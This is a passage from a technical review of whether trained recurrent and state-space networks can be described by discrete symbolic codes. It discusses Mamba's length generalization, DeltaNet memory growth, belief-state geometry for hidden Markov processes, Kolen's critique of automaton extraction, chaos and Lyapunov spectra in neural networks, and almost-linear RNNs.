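- Random noise helped the smallest model slightly and the other two not at all.
- Noise with the same mean and variance as real final states greatly improved the two smaller models but did not fix the largest.
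- The final hidden state from an unrelated passage fixed all three, up to 32,000 tokens.
- The hidden state from the previous part of the same long text worked about equally well.

The repair worked better when the starting states were closer to real ones. After 500 training steps, about 0.1 per cent of the original training, the models worked on sequences of up to 128,000 tokens. A repaired model had larger hidden states than the original at almost every position, so large states were not in themselves the problem. But the distribution of the repaired model's states no longer changed much beyond the training length.

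The two accounts describe different failures. In Buitrago Ruiz and Gu's account, the rest of the network mishandles unfamiliar hidden states, and more varied training can correct this. In Chung and colleagues' account, the hidden states for different symbols eventually overlap, and then no readout can tell them apart. A language model's hidden states can settle into a stable distribution because the influence of old tokens can fade, but a permutation tracker must preserve the effect of every swap. Training from varied starting states might reduce the tracker's drift or make its readout more tolerant of drift, but it can't enable an affine update to correct errors.

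One result of Buitrago Ruiz and Gu fits this distinction. They trained small models to copy sequences of 50 to 100 tokens exactly, then tested them on sequences of 300. Starting the models from the final states of other sequences raised accuracy from 27 to 47 per cent, but most tokens were still wrong.

### What Mamba learns from its training lengths

In *Probing Length Generalization in Mamba via Image Reconstruction*, Rathjens, Schiewer and colleagues (2026) made the failure visible by training small Mamba models to redraw handwritten characters from random patches. The drawings were best when the input was about twice as long as the longest training sequence. They deteriorated sharply at about four times the length of that training sequence, and soon became worse than an average of all the pictures. Adding layers improved the drawings but did not change the length at which they deteriorated.

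Models trained on longer sequences also updated their memory more slowly. When the researchers switched to a second picture halfway through, a model trained on up to 1,024 patches had lost all trace of the first after 8,192 patches of the second. A model trained on up to 4,096 patches still showed parts of it. Rathjens and colleagues conclude that Mamba adapts its whole strategy to the sequence lengths it is trained on. They could not reproduce an earlier finding that a hidden state that is too large causes the failure.

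The length at which a model starts to fail also depends on how it was trained. In *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization* (2026), a Mamba-2 model trained with weight decay, which keeps the weights small, got worse almost as soon as sequences exceeded its training length. Versions of dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, extended the range fourfold on a test that required finding one fact in a long text.

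A model that degrades on long sequences may still do better than the alternatives. *Fixed State, Long Reach* (2026) compares models trained on sequences of 1,024 tokens. At twice that length, a Mamba model found 76 per cent of the hidden facts and an attention model found 12 per cent. At sixteen times the length, the Mamba model found 22 per cent and the attention model found none.

### Hidden states that keep growing

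Some affine models fail more severely, because their hidden states grow until the computer can no longer represent them. *SANE* (2026) describes this in RWKV-7, a relative of DeltaNet. RWKV-7's predictions gradually got worse beyond the training length. Near 20 million tokens, the magnitude of its hidden state passed 10¹⁹, and then the numbers overflowed. The growth began in a few small parts of the hidden state.

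Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Gated DeltaNet-2*, worked out how this can happen in Gated DeltaNet-2. At each step the model erases something from its memory before writing. Leaving aside a general decay, the erasing step multiplies the memory by

I − k(b ∗ k)ᵀ

Here I is the identity matrix, k is a unit vector that marks what to erase, b is a gate with a value between 0 and 1 for each component, and b ∗ k multiplies the two component by component. In older models b was a single number, so erasing could never enlarge the memory. With a separate gate for each component, the model reads along one direction and erases along another.

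For example, take k = (0.6, 0.8) and b = (1, 0). The erasing step has eigenvalues 1 and 0.64, neither above 1, yet it makes a memory along (0.8, −0.6), at right angles to k, about 11 per cent longer. In the most favourable direction, a memory becomes 15 per cent longer. If the next step has a different k and b, it can stretch the memory again. The eigenvalues of single steps are therefore a poor guide to growth when the matrix changes with every input. Growth can be measured from the product of the matrices, as in the Lyapunov exponent.

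This happened in real training on sequences of 64,000 tokens. Three of eight runs from scratch broke down with numerical errors. When Zhang and colleagues replayed one of them, the memory overflowed at token 52,736. They replayed it again with all writing to the memory switched off after the first 64 tokens, and the memory still grew, while in two older models it decayed. Another run finished with a normal training loss even though entries in its memory had reached 3 × 10³⁶, about a hundredth of the largest 32-bit floating-point number.

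Zhang and colleagues repair the model by dividing the gate equally between reading and erasing, so that both use the same direction and erasing can no longer enlarge the memory. This raised the average score on a set of long-text retrieval tasks by 6.8 points at 128,000 tokens. But the update is still affine, so although it stops errors from growing, it can't correct them along the directions that separate symbols.

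## Networks trained on hidden Markov processes

In the state-tracking tasks, the inputs determine the correct state exactly. A hidden Markov model also has a few discrete states, but it moves between them at random. Each state emits symbols with its own probabilities, and an observer sees only the symbols, which give partial information about the state. These models are a good test of discrete descriptions because the source of the data is itself discrete. If training ever copies the source's states into a network, we would expect to find them in networks trained on this data.

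### Random switching without separate attractors

Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, trained networks to generate such sequences. Their simplest hidden Markov model has two states and three symbols. State 1 emits symbol 1 in 99 per cent of steps, state 2 emits symbol 3 in 99 per cent, and both emit symbol 2 the rest of the time. The model has a 0.05 probability of changing state at each step, so it produces runs of 1s and runs of 3s that last 20 steps on average, with an occasional 2.

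The networks studied in detail have 150 ReLU units, which pass positive values on unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. The update is deterministic, so the randomness has to come from outside, as 100 Gaussian random numbers at every step. The readout gives each symbol a score, and the output symbol is drawn at random based on the scores. No single sequence is the correct output, so training compares batches of sequences from the network with batches from the hidden Markov model. The trained networks closely matched the hidden Markov model in how often each symbol appears, how often one symbol follows another, and how often the output changes.

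When Torre and colleagues switched the noise off, the network always settled at a single fixed point. With the noise on, its state followed a closed orbit, always in the same direction. It lingered in a slow region where the network mostly emitted 1, then crossed quickly to another slow region where it mostly emitted 3. An analyst might instead expect two stable fixed points, one per hidden state, with the noise occasionally pushing the network from one to the other.

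Noise with an average of zero can sustain this motion because the ReLU units cut off negative values. A unit that receives only noise with a standard deviation of 1 has an average output of about 0.4. The noise therefore pushes the state steadily outwards, while the recurrent connections pull it back.

The network's design helps explain the single fixed point. The update, as Torre and colleagues write it, has no constant term, so without input, doubling the network's hidden state doubles the next one. If any nonzero state were a fixed point, all its positive multiples would be too, and none of them could be an isolated attractor. The design therefore ruled out a separate stable point for each hidden state of the Markov process, at least with the noise off. (The same argument implies that the orbit's radius grows with the standard deviation of the noise, not with the variance, as Torre and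 colleagues report.) The experiment still shows that a network can reproduce the statistics without such points.

### Six neurons that trigger the jumps

Torre and colleagues divided the orbit into three zones by how many steps the network takes, on average, to change its most likely symbol:

| Zone | Steps until the change | Local behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster | more than 8 | Deviations shrink in nearly every direction, and the noise decides when the state leaves |
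| Kick-zone | 2 to 8 | A few directions are unstable and push the state away from the cluster |
| Transition | fewer than 2 | The state moves almost deterministically to the next cluster |

To check this, they started 30 runs from the same hidden state with different noise. Runs that started in a cluster spread out, and some crossed the kick-zone while others turned back. Runs that started in a transition stayed close together.

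In the network trained on the two-state model, two groups of three "kick neurons" start the jumps, one group for each direction. When the network's state is in a cluster, their total input is strongly negative, so they are silent. In the kick-zone, their input is close to zero, so a little noise can switch them on. The neurons in each group excite one another and inhibit the other group. Two larger populations, about 70 neurons in all, accumulate the noise and drive the kick neurons.

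The interventions support this account. Silencing the kick neurons, or removing the noise from the population that drives them, trapped the network in its current cluster. Doubling the kick neurons' activity or the noise carried the state past the opposite cluster. The network kept switching when the researchers manipulated neurons outside these populations.

A two-state model fitted to the output would match the output's statistics but misrepresent this mechanism. The model's chance of switching is 5 per cent at every step, however long the current state has lasted, whereas the network's chance depends on how close the hidden state is to the kick-zone. Two hidden states in the same cluster can therefore have different chances of switching soon, so a partition into two clusters is not faithful.

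The difference may even show in the output. In the two-state model, the length of a stay in one state has a standard deviation of 19.5 steps, and about one stay in seven ends within three steps. Torre and colleagues describe the network's switching as quasi-periodic, which would make very short and very long stays rarer than in the model. Three of their four similarity measures use only single symbols or neighbouring pairs, so they would barely detect this difference. A histogram of stay lengths would be a better test.

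Fixed-point analysis alone would also miss the mechanism. The networks never received zero input in training, and a search for fixed points at zero input finds one stable point but neither of the two slow regions. Counting slow regions doesn't recover the hidden states either. Among networks trained on models whose states form a chain from "mostly 1" to "mostly 3", those trained on five states had no more slow regions than those trained on two. The networks trained on five states produced the finer gradations through the angle between the readout and the plane of the orbit. Networks trained on models with more complicated connections combined several orbits of the same kind.

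All these models had symmetric transitions and few symbols, so natural behaviour may require something more complicated.

### What a predictor has to keep track of

Predicting a hidden Markov process is harder than generating it. A generator is in one state at a time, while a predictor has to infer that state from the symbols. The best it can do is keep a probability for each state, and this list of probabilities is its belief. The probabilities add up to 1, so with three states a belief is a point in a triangle, and each corner represents certainty about one state.

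Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, write Bayes' rule for updating a belief η after a symbol x as

η′ = ηT(x) / (sum of the entries of ηT(x))

The entry in row i and column j of the matrix T(x) is the probability that the process, when in state i, emits x and moves to state j.

They tested it on Mess3, a process with three states and the symbols a, b and c. At each step, Mess3 stays in its current state with probability 0.9 or moves to one of the other two, with probability 0.05 each. It then emits the new state's most likely symbol with probability 0.85, or one of the other two symbols, with probability 0.075 each. The most likely symbols for states 1, 2 and 3 are a, b and c respectively.

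Before any symbol, each state has a probability of 1/3. An a changes the belief to (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). Suppose that b comes next. The possible move between states first changes the belief to (0.7725, 0.1138, 0.1138). We then multiply each entry by the probability that its state emits b, which gives 0.0579, 0.0967 and 0.0085. These add up to 0.1632, and dividing by this total gives the new belief. A third symbol, a, works the same way:

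| Symbols so far | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| a | 0.850 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| ab | 0.355 | 0.593 | 0.052 |
| aba | 0.860 | 0.119 | 0.020 |

The beliefs after a and aba assign almost the same probability to state 1, but they imply different probabilities for the next symbol. After a, b and c each have a probability of 16 per cent. After aba, the probabilities are 19 per cent for b and 13 per cent for c.

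### Why the beliefs form a fractal

Each of the three symbols maps the whole triangle onto a smaller one, which has about 35 per cent of the area and is shifted towards a different corner. The next symbol maps these three triangles onto nine smaller ones, and the one after that maps those onto 27. The last few symbols determine which small triangle the belief is in, and earlier symbols determine where in that triangle it lies. Repeating this without end produces a fractal, a pattern whose parts contain smaller, distorted copies of the whole.

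For Mess3, any two of these beliefs give different predictions. If state 1 has probability p, the next symbol is a with probability 0.114 + 0.659p, and the same formula holds for the other two states and their symbols. Each belief is therefore a separate functional state. An ideal predictor of this three-state process has infinitely many functional states, so it has no faithful description with finitely many symbols.

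Jurgens and Crutchfield (2021), in *Divergent Predictive States*, explain that this is usual for finite generators. The exceptions include generators in which the current state and the emitted symbol always determine the next state, as in the transition table of a finite automaton. Once an observer knows the state of such a generator, they never lose track of it. Another process that Shai and colleagues used emits two random bits and then a third bit that is 1 exactly when the first two differ. It has five hidden states, and an ideal observer moves among only 36 beliefs, so a finite table describes that observer exactly.

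Counting beliefs can also overestimate the number of functional states. Jurgens and Crutchfield give a two-state generator whose beliefs form a Cantor set, the points that remain after removing the middle third of a line, then of each remaining piece, and so on. We can get this pattern from a generator that emits A or B with equal probability in either state. When it emits A from state 1, it moves to state 2 with probability 2/3, and when it emits A from state 2, it stays there. B follows the same rule with the states swapped. Each A therefore divides the probability of state 1 by three, and each B does the same to state 2. But the output is a series of fair coin flips, so all these beliefs give the same predictions and one functional state is enough.

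A set of beliefs can be fractal without chaos. Nearby states separate in a chaotic system, but in Mess3, different beliefs move closer together when they are updated on the same symbols. After aaa, the probability of state 1 lies between 0.977 and 0.989, whatever came before. A table based on the last few symbols can therefore approximate the belief well. *Transformers as Multi-task Learners* (2025) uses the same idea in a proof that approximates the full belief with one computed from a window of recent symbols. The window has to be long enough, because after ab, the probability of state 2 can still be anywhere from 0.39 to 0.93, depending on the earlier symbols.

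### The triangle inside trained networks

Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer to predict the next symbol of Mess3 from up to ten symbols. They recorded its final-layer activations, which have 64 dimensions, and used linear regression to find the map

b ≈ Wa + c

from each activation vector a to the correct belief b. The resulting flat projection of the activations closely reproduced the fractal. It appeared gradually during training, and it was still there when they fitted the map on only 20 per cent of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the regression sent every activation to the middle of the triangle, so the regression wasn't simply drawing the shape it had been given.

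In Mess3, the belief is a linear function of the next-symbol probabilities, so a network that represented only those probabilities would also produce the fractal. This makes the fractal weaker evidence than it looks. The process with 36 beliefs is a better test, because many of its beliefs give the same prediction for the next symbol and differ only in their predictions for later ones. In that process, distances between the network's representations matched distances between beliefs (R² = 0.95) much better than distances between next-symbol predictions (R² = 0.31). The close match to beliefs required combining activations from all the layers. Shai and colleagues did not test how the network updates its beliefs.

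Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) found in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* that a transformer does this in two stages. Attention can't apply Bayes' rule one symbol at a time, so it adds up a separate correction for each earlier symbol, with the corrections shrinking as the symbols get further away. For the sequence ab, their formula for this sum gives (0.51, 0.63, −0.14), which can't be a belief because one entry is negative. These sums form a different fractal, which the next part of the layer turns into approximately the right one.

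Recurrent networks can update a belief symbol by symbol. Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, found the Mess3 fractal in simple recurrent networks, GRUs and LSTMs as well as transformers. They also used processes that no finite hidden Markov model can generate. One of them, the Bloch Walk, can be described compactly with a single quantum bit. An ideal predictor of it only has to track a point in a disc, given by two real numbers, and move the point by a fixed rule for each symbol. The LSTMs and transformers learned to represent this disc. The angles between their representations matched the theory with an R² of at least 0.99, compared with 0.42 to 0.56 for an approximation based on the last three symbols. The networks need no quantum hardware, because ordinary real numbers are enough to store the point.

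The LSTMs trained on Mess3 carried a belief forward while the hidden state changed, so *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) is too broad in concluding that LSTMs can't do this. The LSTMs in that paper may have failed because every sequence came from a new five-state model, which the network had to read from a header. Mamba succeeded at the same task, and its final layer formed five clusters, one for each hidden state. Each cluster gives only the most likely state, while good predictions also depend on how likely the others are, so it would be a mistake to read the clusters as a five-state automaton.

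Networks may not converge to the exact beliefs. In *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, Farrugia-Roberts (2026) trained 16 small transformers on Mess3 for ten times as long as Shai and colleagues had. The fit to the beliefs kept improving. In a single run ten times longer still, the fit got slightly worse and then seemed to level off. Farrugia-Roberts suggests the network was approaching a nearby representation that it can express exactly.

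Language models can also form beliefs about a process they never trained on. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open models prompts of 20,000 symbols from each of 40 hidden Markov models. Linear regression recovered the beliefs with a peak R² of 0.83 to 0.99. When the researchers replaced the beliefs at the last ten positions in the later layers with those from another sequence, the predictions shifted to those that the new beliefs imply. Random beliefs did not have this effect.

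This is better evidence than regression alone, though the edit also changes the next-symbol probabilities, which may account for the shift. Balcells and colleagues also edited beliefs in a direction that leaves those probabilities unchanged. Later layers registered the edit, but it is not yet known whether it affects later predictions. The models could have reached their accuracy without beliefs. In each family of processes, the typical accuracy of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, matched that of a rule based on the last three to five symbols. Such a rule can be small, since a table covering the last four symbols has 81 rows when there are three possible symbols.

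### Is a finite generator a symbolic description?

This can be called a symbolic description because it is short and exact. Three states, two probabilities (0.05 for each possible move between states and 0.85 for each state's most likely symbol) and Bayes' rule determine what an ideal predictor of Mess3 predicts after any sequence. No finite table can do that. A counter machine, which clearly counts as symbolic, also has a short set of rules and an unlimited number of configurations.

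A faithful description can assign each configuration of a counter machine to the network as a discrete state. The hidden states of Mess3, however, belong to the process that produced the data, and the symbols never fully reveal them. No matter how many a's arrive, the probability of state 1 never rises above about 0.989. The network can be in the same hidden state while the process is in any of its three states, so no partition of the network's hidden states can determine which state the process is in.

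Shai and colleagues point out that infinitely many hidden Markov models generate the same process, so the data don't uniquely determine the three states. The network receives only the symbols, and the regression finds the triangle because the analyst chose one of these models and used its belief states as targets. No hidden Markov model with finitely many states generates the Bloch Walk, yet the networks represent its predictions in the same way, as a point that moves with each symbol.

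As a description of a predictor, the generator resembles the running total in the sentiment classifiers, which consists of a few real numbers with a readable rule for updating them. It is not a faithful discrete description in the sense used for the other networks. The names of the hidden states make the numbers easier to interpret, but the network's predictions depend on the numbers.

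## Chaotic networks and their symbolic codes

The networks that imitated hidden Markov models needed outside noise to produce random-looking output, but a chaotic network can produce it without noise. In *Fool's Gold*, Kolen (1993) used such a network to argue that automaton extraction can return a machine that the network doesn't contain.

The network has three tanh units and no input. It outputs A when the first unit is below zero and B otherwise. Kolen ran it from 1,000 hidden states inside a ball of radius 0.01. After one step, all of them gave B. At step 7, they gave both outputs for the first time. At step 10 they all gave A, but by step 17 they were spreading out along a sheet and gave both outputs again. By step 50 they covered the whole attractor.

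Any method that groups nearby hidden states would put the 1,000 starting states in one cluster. But Kolen objects that these states don't belong to one functional state, because their outputs differ by step 7.

### Why a finite table fails

Smaller clusters only postpone the problem. Suppose we divide the attractor into any finite number of regions and write a transition table for them. If the table gives each region exactly one next region, states that start in the same region must always stay together. But if every small ball of states eventually spreads over the whole attractor, states from one region will end up in all the others, so some entry in the table needs more than one outcome. Someone who saw only the symbols would think the network behaved randomly. Kolen adds that it is very difficult, and probably intractable, to tell a random machine with few states from a deterministic machine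 with many.

Without input, a table with 100 symbols must return to an earlier symbol within 100 steps, and from then on it repeats. A finite table therefore can't match a network forever if the network's output never settles into a loop.

Kolen's claim that sensitivity to the starting state breaks every partition is slightly too strong. The rule that sends x to 3.6x(1 − x) is chaotic, but after a while the state alternates between a low band, from 0.32 to 0.60, and a high band, from 0.79 to 0.90. If the output shows only which band the state is in, a table with two symbols is exact for any number of steps. Nearby states still separate within each band, but the output doesn't depend on where in the band they are. A positive Lyapunov exponent therefore rules out a finite description only if the separation eventually affects the output, as it does in the three-unit network.

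### The rotating point

Kolen's other argument is about how an observer chooses the symbols. A point moves round a circle at constant speed. At regular intervals, an observer writes l if the point is to the left of a line through the centre and r if it is to the right. If the point moves 50 degrees per interval, it crosses half the circle in 3.6 intervals, so each run of identical symbols is three or four long. Kolen treats a run of r's followed by a run of l's as a sentence. At this speed, the point produces three different sentences: rrrllll, rrrrlll and rrrrllll.

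A slower point produces longer runs, but the numbers of r's and l's in a sentence never differ by more than one. If we pool the sentences from points of every speed, we get a language much like a^n b^n. This language is context-free, so a pushdown automaton can recognise it. If the observer divides the circle into three regions instead of two, the pooled language resembles a^n b^n c^n, which is context-sensitive and which no pushdown automaton can recognise. The points move as before, so Kolen concludes that the complexity comes from the observer.

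However, these languages belong to an infinite population of points. A single point produces at most three different sentences when the circle is divided into two regions and at most seven when it is divided into three, and a finite automaton can recognise any finite set of sentences. The point that moves 50 degrees at a time returns to its start after 36 intervals, so a table with 36 states describes it exactly, however the observer divides the circle. Kolen compares the population to the speakers of a natural language, but someone who extracts an automaton from a trained network is studying only one network with fixed weights.

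If a point moves around a circle in equal steps, each an irrational fraction of the full circle, its symbols never settle into a repeating sequence, and no finite table can describe them exactly. This motion isn't chaotic, because two points that start a degree apart stay a degree apart, so the lack of a finite table doesn't imply chaos. One real number, the angle, and one rule for updating it describe the motion exactly.

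The argument shows that a symbolic description depends on where the analyst draws the boundaries. In a trained network, the readout restricts this choice, because the outputs determine which hidden states are functionally the same. Kolen accepts that extraction is harmless when an engineer uses the network only to find an automaton and then discards the network. The paper's broader claim, that the concepts of automata theory make no sense for systems with continuous states, is too strong. Networks with a separate stable state for each symbol, such as those that Omlin and Giles built by hand, behave exactly like automata.

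### Chaos in random networks

Kolen's network is an illustration and not one trained on a task, but chaos is common in large networks with strong random connections. Sompolinsky, Crisanti and Sommers introduced the standard example in 1988. Engelken, Wolf and Abbott (2020), in *Lyapunov spectra of chaotic recurrent neural networks*, write it as

dh_i/dt = −h_i + Σ_j J_ij · tanh(h_j)

The network has N units and no input. The weights J_ij are random, with mean 0 and standard deviation g/√N, so g sets the strength of the connections. Time is in multiples of the units' time constant.

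The state with every unit at zero is a fixed point. Near it, tanh(h) is almost equal to h, so a small deviation along an eigenvector of J grows at a rate of μ − 1, where μ is the real part of the eigenvalue. In a large network, the eigenvalues of J fill a disc of radius g. If g is below 1, every deviation dies out and activity returns to zero. If g is above 1, some deviations grow until tanh flattens out and limits them. Sompolinsky and colleagues showed that in the limit of a very large network, chaos is the only stable result when g is above 1.

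Just above g = 1 the chaos is weak. The largest Lyapunov exponent is about (g − 1)²/2, so at g = 1.2 a small deviation takes about 35 time constants to double. Chaos can begin differently in other networks. Pazó (2024) found in *Discontinuous transition to chaos in a canonical random neural network* that chaos begins abruptly if the function that replaces tanh is less steep at zero than on either side. When a few connections are far stronger than the rest, the transition is gradual and the chaos has few dimensions, according to *Slow Transition to Low-Dimensional Chaos in Heavy-Tailed Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025).

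### What the full Lyapunov spectrum adds

A network with N units has N Lyapunov exponents, one for each independent direction, and together they form its Lyapunov spectrum. The procedure that Vogt and colleagues used, with a set of perpendicular vectors, can find all of them. Two useful quantities follow from the spectrum:

- The entropy rate is the sum of the positive exponents.
- The attractor dimension is the number of exponents, counted from the largest down, that add up to zero. It is usually a fraction, since the total crosses zero between two exponents.

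If the exponents are 0.5, 0 and −2, the entropy rate is 0.5 nats, or about 0.72 bits, per unit of time. The first two exponents add up to 0.5, and adding a quarter of the third brings the total to zero, so the dimension is 2.25.

*Lyapunov spectrum of random neural networks* (Clark, 2026) explains what the entropy rate means for symbolic descriptions. If we divide the space of hidden states into cells and record which cell the network is in at each step, the entropy rate is the rate at which this sequence supplies new information when the cells are chosen to maximize that rate. It is at most the sum of the positive Lyapunov exponents, and equals that sum under suitable conditions. A finite table without input supplies no new information once it starts to repeat itself, so the entropy rate is how much information per unit of time the table would be missing.

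Engelken and colleagues found that in large random networks the entropy rate and the attractor dimension both grow in proportion to the number of units, N. A symbolic code thus needs twice as many bits per unit of time to track 2,000 units as to track 1,000. But the attractor dimension never exceeded 10 per cent of N, because most combinations of activity never occur.

Principal component analysis, a common way of counting the dimensions of a network's activity, is less reliable here because it gives different answers for h and tanh(h), although both describe the same motion. The attractor dimension is the same for both.

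These results came from simulations. Sompolinsky and colleagues had left calculating the full spectrum as an open problem, and Clark solved it in October 2026 for the limit of large networks. The AI model GPT-6 Astra produced the first derivation after working alone for 100 minutes. Clark then found a simpler one with help from that model and Claude Opus 5.5.

The simpler derivation starts by subtracting a number s from every exponent, which only requires multiplying each Jacobian by a constant. Directions whose exponents were below s now shrink, and the others grow. Counting the shrinking directions for every s gives the whole spectrum. To do this for a very large network, Clark adds one unit and works out how the rest of the network affects it. The derivation assumes that two limits can be taken in either order. Its predictions closely match simulations with 4,096 units, and it confirms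 that the entropy rate and dimension grow in proportion to N.

### LSTMs with and without text

Gated networks can be chaotic too. In *A recurrent neural network without chaos*, Laurent and von Brecht (2016) drew random weights for an LSTM with two units and found that, without input, it had a fractal attractor. They then took 100,000 starting states that differed by at most about 10⁻⁷ in each component. After 200 steps, these states covered almost the entire attractor.

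An LSTM with 228 units, trained to predict the next word in newspaper text, showed the same sensitivity. With all inputs set to zero, two hidden states that started about 10⁻⁷ apart eventually followed completely different, irregular paths. When the network read real text, two hidden states that started far apart instead came together after about 70 words.

This LSTM is therefore chaotic, but the chaos has little effect on how it processes text. A network trained on text has never run on a long series of zeros. While it processes text, its hidden state depends mainly on recent words, and differences caused by earlier words fade. An analyst who measured the Lyapunov exponent only at zero input would wrongly conclude that no finite description could work for long.

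Laurent and von Brecht also designed a gated network that cannot be chaotic at zero input, because every hidden state then decays to zero. They compared it with an LSTM by perplexity, a measure of prediction error for which lower is better. With five million parameters each, the chaos-free network scored 106.3 and the LSTM 105.1. On a second dataset the scores were 142.0 and 139.9. Chaos is evidently not necessary for predicting words. Removing it doesn't turn a network into an automaton, however, because the chaos-free network has only one attractor at zero input and so can't hold even one bit indefinitely without input, which the one-bit unit can do.

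### What inputs and training do to chaos

The same suppression occurs in random networks. Engelken and colleagues added a separate fluctuating input to each unit. As they made the inputs stronger, the largest exponent, the entropy rate and the attractor dimension fell, and with strong enough inputs the entropy rate reached zero. Strong inputs suppress chaos by pushing more units into the flat parts of tanh, where deviations shrink, and by making the Jacobian change faster, so that a deviation has less time to grow in any one direction. Once the chaos is gone, almost all starting states converge to a single path that depends only on the inputs.

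Training can also remove chaos. Engelken and colleagues trained a chaotic network with 200 units and g = 1.5 to produce a sine wave. They used FORCE, a method that adjusts the readout while the network runs and feeds the output back into the units. After training, the state followed a closed orbit, so the attractor had one dimension. The largest Lyapunov exponent was 0, because a shift along a closed orbit neither grows nor shrinks. With no positive exponent, the entropy rate was also 0.

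On a second task, Full-FORCE, a variant of FORCE that changes all the recurrent weights, gave the most stable network of the three training methods compared, as measured by their exponents. However, negative exponents guarantee recovery only from very small disturbances. A larger disturbance can move the state to a different attractor, as a strong enough pulse does in the three-bit network.

*Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025) explains that chaotic networks are also hard to train because their activity is irregular and sensitive to disturbances. It recommends keeping chaos under control during training, though rich activity beforehand can help.

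How the attractors change during training is less clear. *High-dimensional dynamical systems* (2025) calls their stability during training a promising but very challenging problem. *Learning-Induced Dynamical Transition in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) has since developed a theory for one version of this problem, in which feedback slowly changes the weights as the network runs, and compared the theory with simulations.

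### An exact code for a chaotic rule

For networks that do remain chaotic, mathematicians have a reply to Kolen. It comes from symbolic dynamics, the study of the symbol sequences that a moving state produces as it passes from region to region. The simplest example is the rule

x → 4x(1 − x)

with a cut at 1/2. We write 0 when x is below 1/2 and 1 when it is above. Kolen used this very rule and cut as an example of a deterministic system that looks random.

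A start at 0.2 goes to 0.64, 0.92, 0.29, 0.82 and 0.59, so its code begins 011011. In general, the first two symbols narrow the starting value down to one of four intervals:

| First two symbols | Starting value |
|---|---|
| 00 | 0 to 0.146 |
| 01 | 0.146 to 0.5 |
| 11 | 0.5 to 0.854 |
| 10 | 0.854 to 1 |

The rule stretches each half of the range over the whole range. After two steps, each of the four intervals also covers the whole range, so either symbol can come next. The same is true after any number of symbols, so every binary sequence occurs. Each new symbol cuts the remaining interval in two. After 10 symbols the widest interval is about 0.0015 across, and after 20 symbols about 0.0000015. An infinite sequence leaves only one possible starting value, so every state has its own sequence, except those that ever land exactly on the cut.

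The code also simplifies the rule, because each step just removes the first symbol of the sequence. For example, the rule takes 0.2 to 0.64, and the sequence for 0.64 is the sequence for 0.2 without its first symbol. The code therefore represents the rule exactly, and it makes cycles easy to find. The sequence 010101… repeats every two steps, so its starting value must return to itself after two steps. That value is about 0.345, which goes to 0.905 and back.

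But the code is not a faithful discrete description, because the current symbol does not determine the next one. Even knowing the last 100 symbols doesn't help, because the state could still be anywhere in the range, and for typical starting values the next symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A finite automaton that predicts from past symbols therefore does no better than guessing, however many states it has. The information about future symbols is in the exact value of x, and each step reveals one more bit of it. This entropy rate of one bit per step equals the Lyapunov exponent, log 2.

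An analyst who knows x to a limited precision can therefore predict only a limited number of symbols. Two starting values 10⁻⁶ apart separate in about 20 steps, as they do under the doubling rule. For example, 0.2 and 0.200001 give the same first 18 symbols, but after 18 steps the states are at 0.23 and 0.54, on opposite sides of the cut. Each further decimal place of precision lets the analyst predict only about 3.3 more symbols.

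The position of the cut matters. Suppose we instead write "middle" when x is between 1/4 and 3/4 and "outer" otherwise. Then 0.2 and 0.8 are both outer, and both go to 0.64, so their sequences are identical. Unlike the cut at 1/2, this division is not a generating partition, which is one that gives almost every state its own sequence. The observer's choice is therefore less arbitrary than the rotating point suggests, because there is a clear test for whether a partition loses information about the state.

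### Almost-linear networks

Finding a good partition for a trained network with many units is harder. Brenner, Hemmer and colleagues (2024), in *Almost-Linear RNNs Yield Highly Interpretable Symbolic Codes in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, build the partition into the network. Their networks learn from recordings of a physical system, then run freely and imitate it. The update is

z(t) = A · z(t−1) + W · Φ(z(t−1)) + b

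Here z is the hidden state, A is a diagonal matrix, W is a full matrix and b is a constant vector. The function Φ leaves most units unchanged and applies ReLU to the other P. Each ReLU unit is either on or off, so there are 2^P combinations, each defining a region in which the update is affine. The symbol for a hidden state is the region it lies in. Affine updates are too simple to produce chaos within a single region, so chaos has to come from how the state moves between regions.

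Chaotic data make the gradients explode during training. To prevent this, Brenner and colleagues put real measurements back into some of the units every 7 to 20 steps, depending on the data. They don't do this when they test the network.

The method was tested on two well-known chaotic systems with three variables each, using networks of 20 units. For the Lorenz system, a simplified model of convection in the atmosphere, two ReLU units were enough, and the network used three of its four regions. The Lorenz attractor has two lobes. In each, the state spirals outwards from an unstable fixed point, and a saddle in the region between the lobes sends it to one or the other. For the Rössler system, one ReLU unit and two regions were enough. The state spirals outwards in one region until it crosses into the other, which returns it after about half a turn.

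Both results closely match the smallest piecewise-linear models of these systems, which other researchers had designed by hand. Brenner and colleagues trained 20 networks and found the same transitions between regions each time, whereas networks with ReLU in every unit divided the attractor differently from run to run.

These small codes capture the overall structure of the attractor but not its precise shape or timing. Networks with ten ReLU units reproduced the shape of the Rössler attractor almost perfectly. One such network visited 45 of its 1,024 regions, and four of those 45 contained 80 per cent of the states.

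The method also gave short codes for medical recordings. A network with three regions reproduced an electrocardiogram. Its largest Lyapunov exponent was 1.96 per second, compared with 2.19 for the data. One region corresponded to the Q wave, a brief dip at the start of each heartbeat's main spike.

In brain scans of people doing several tasks, four regions matched the stage of the experiment 78 per cent of the time. This match is weaker evidence that the regions are natural, because the networks had also learned to predict the stage from the same ReLU units that define the regions, and the researchers chose the best-fitting pairing of regions and stages.

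### What the code provably preserves

Brenner and colleagues proved three results about how a path through the hidden states relates to its symbols:

- The path converges to a fixed point exactly when its symbols end in endless repetition of one symbol.
- The path converges to a cycle of p steps exactly when its symbols end in a block of p symbols that repeats forever.
- The path never becomes periodic exactly when its symbols never do.

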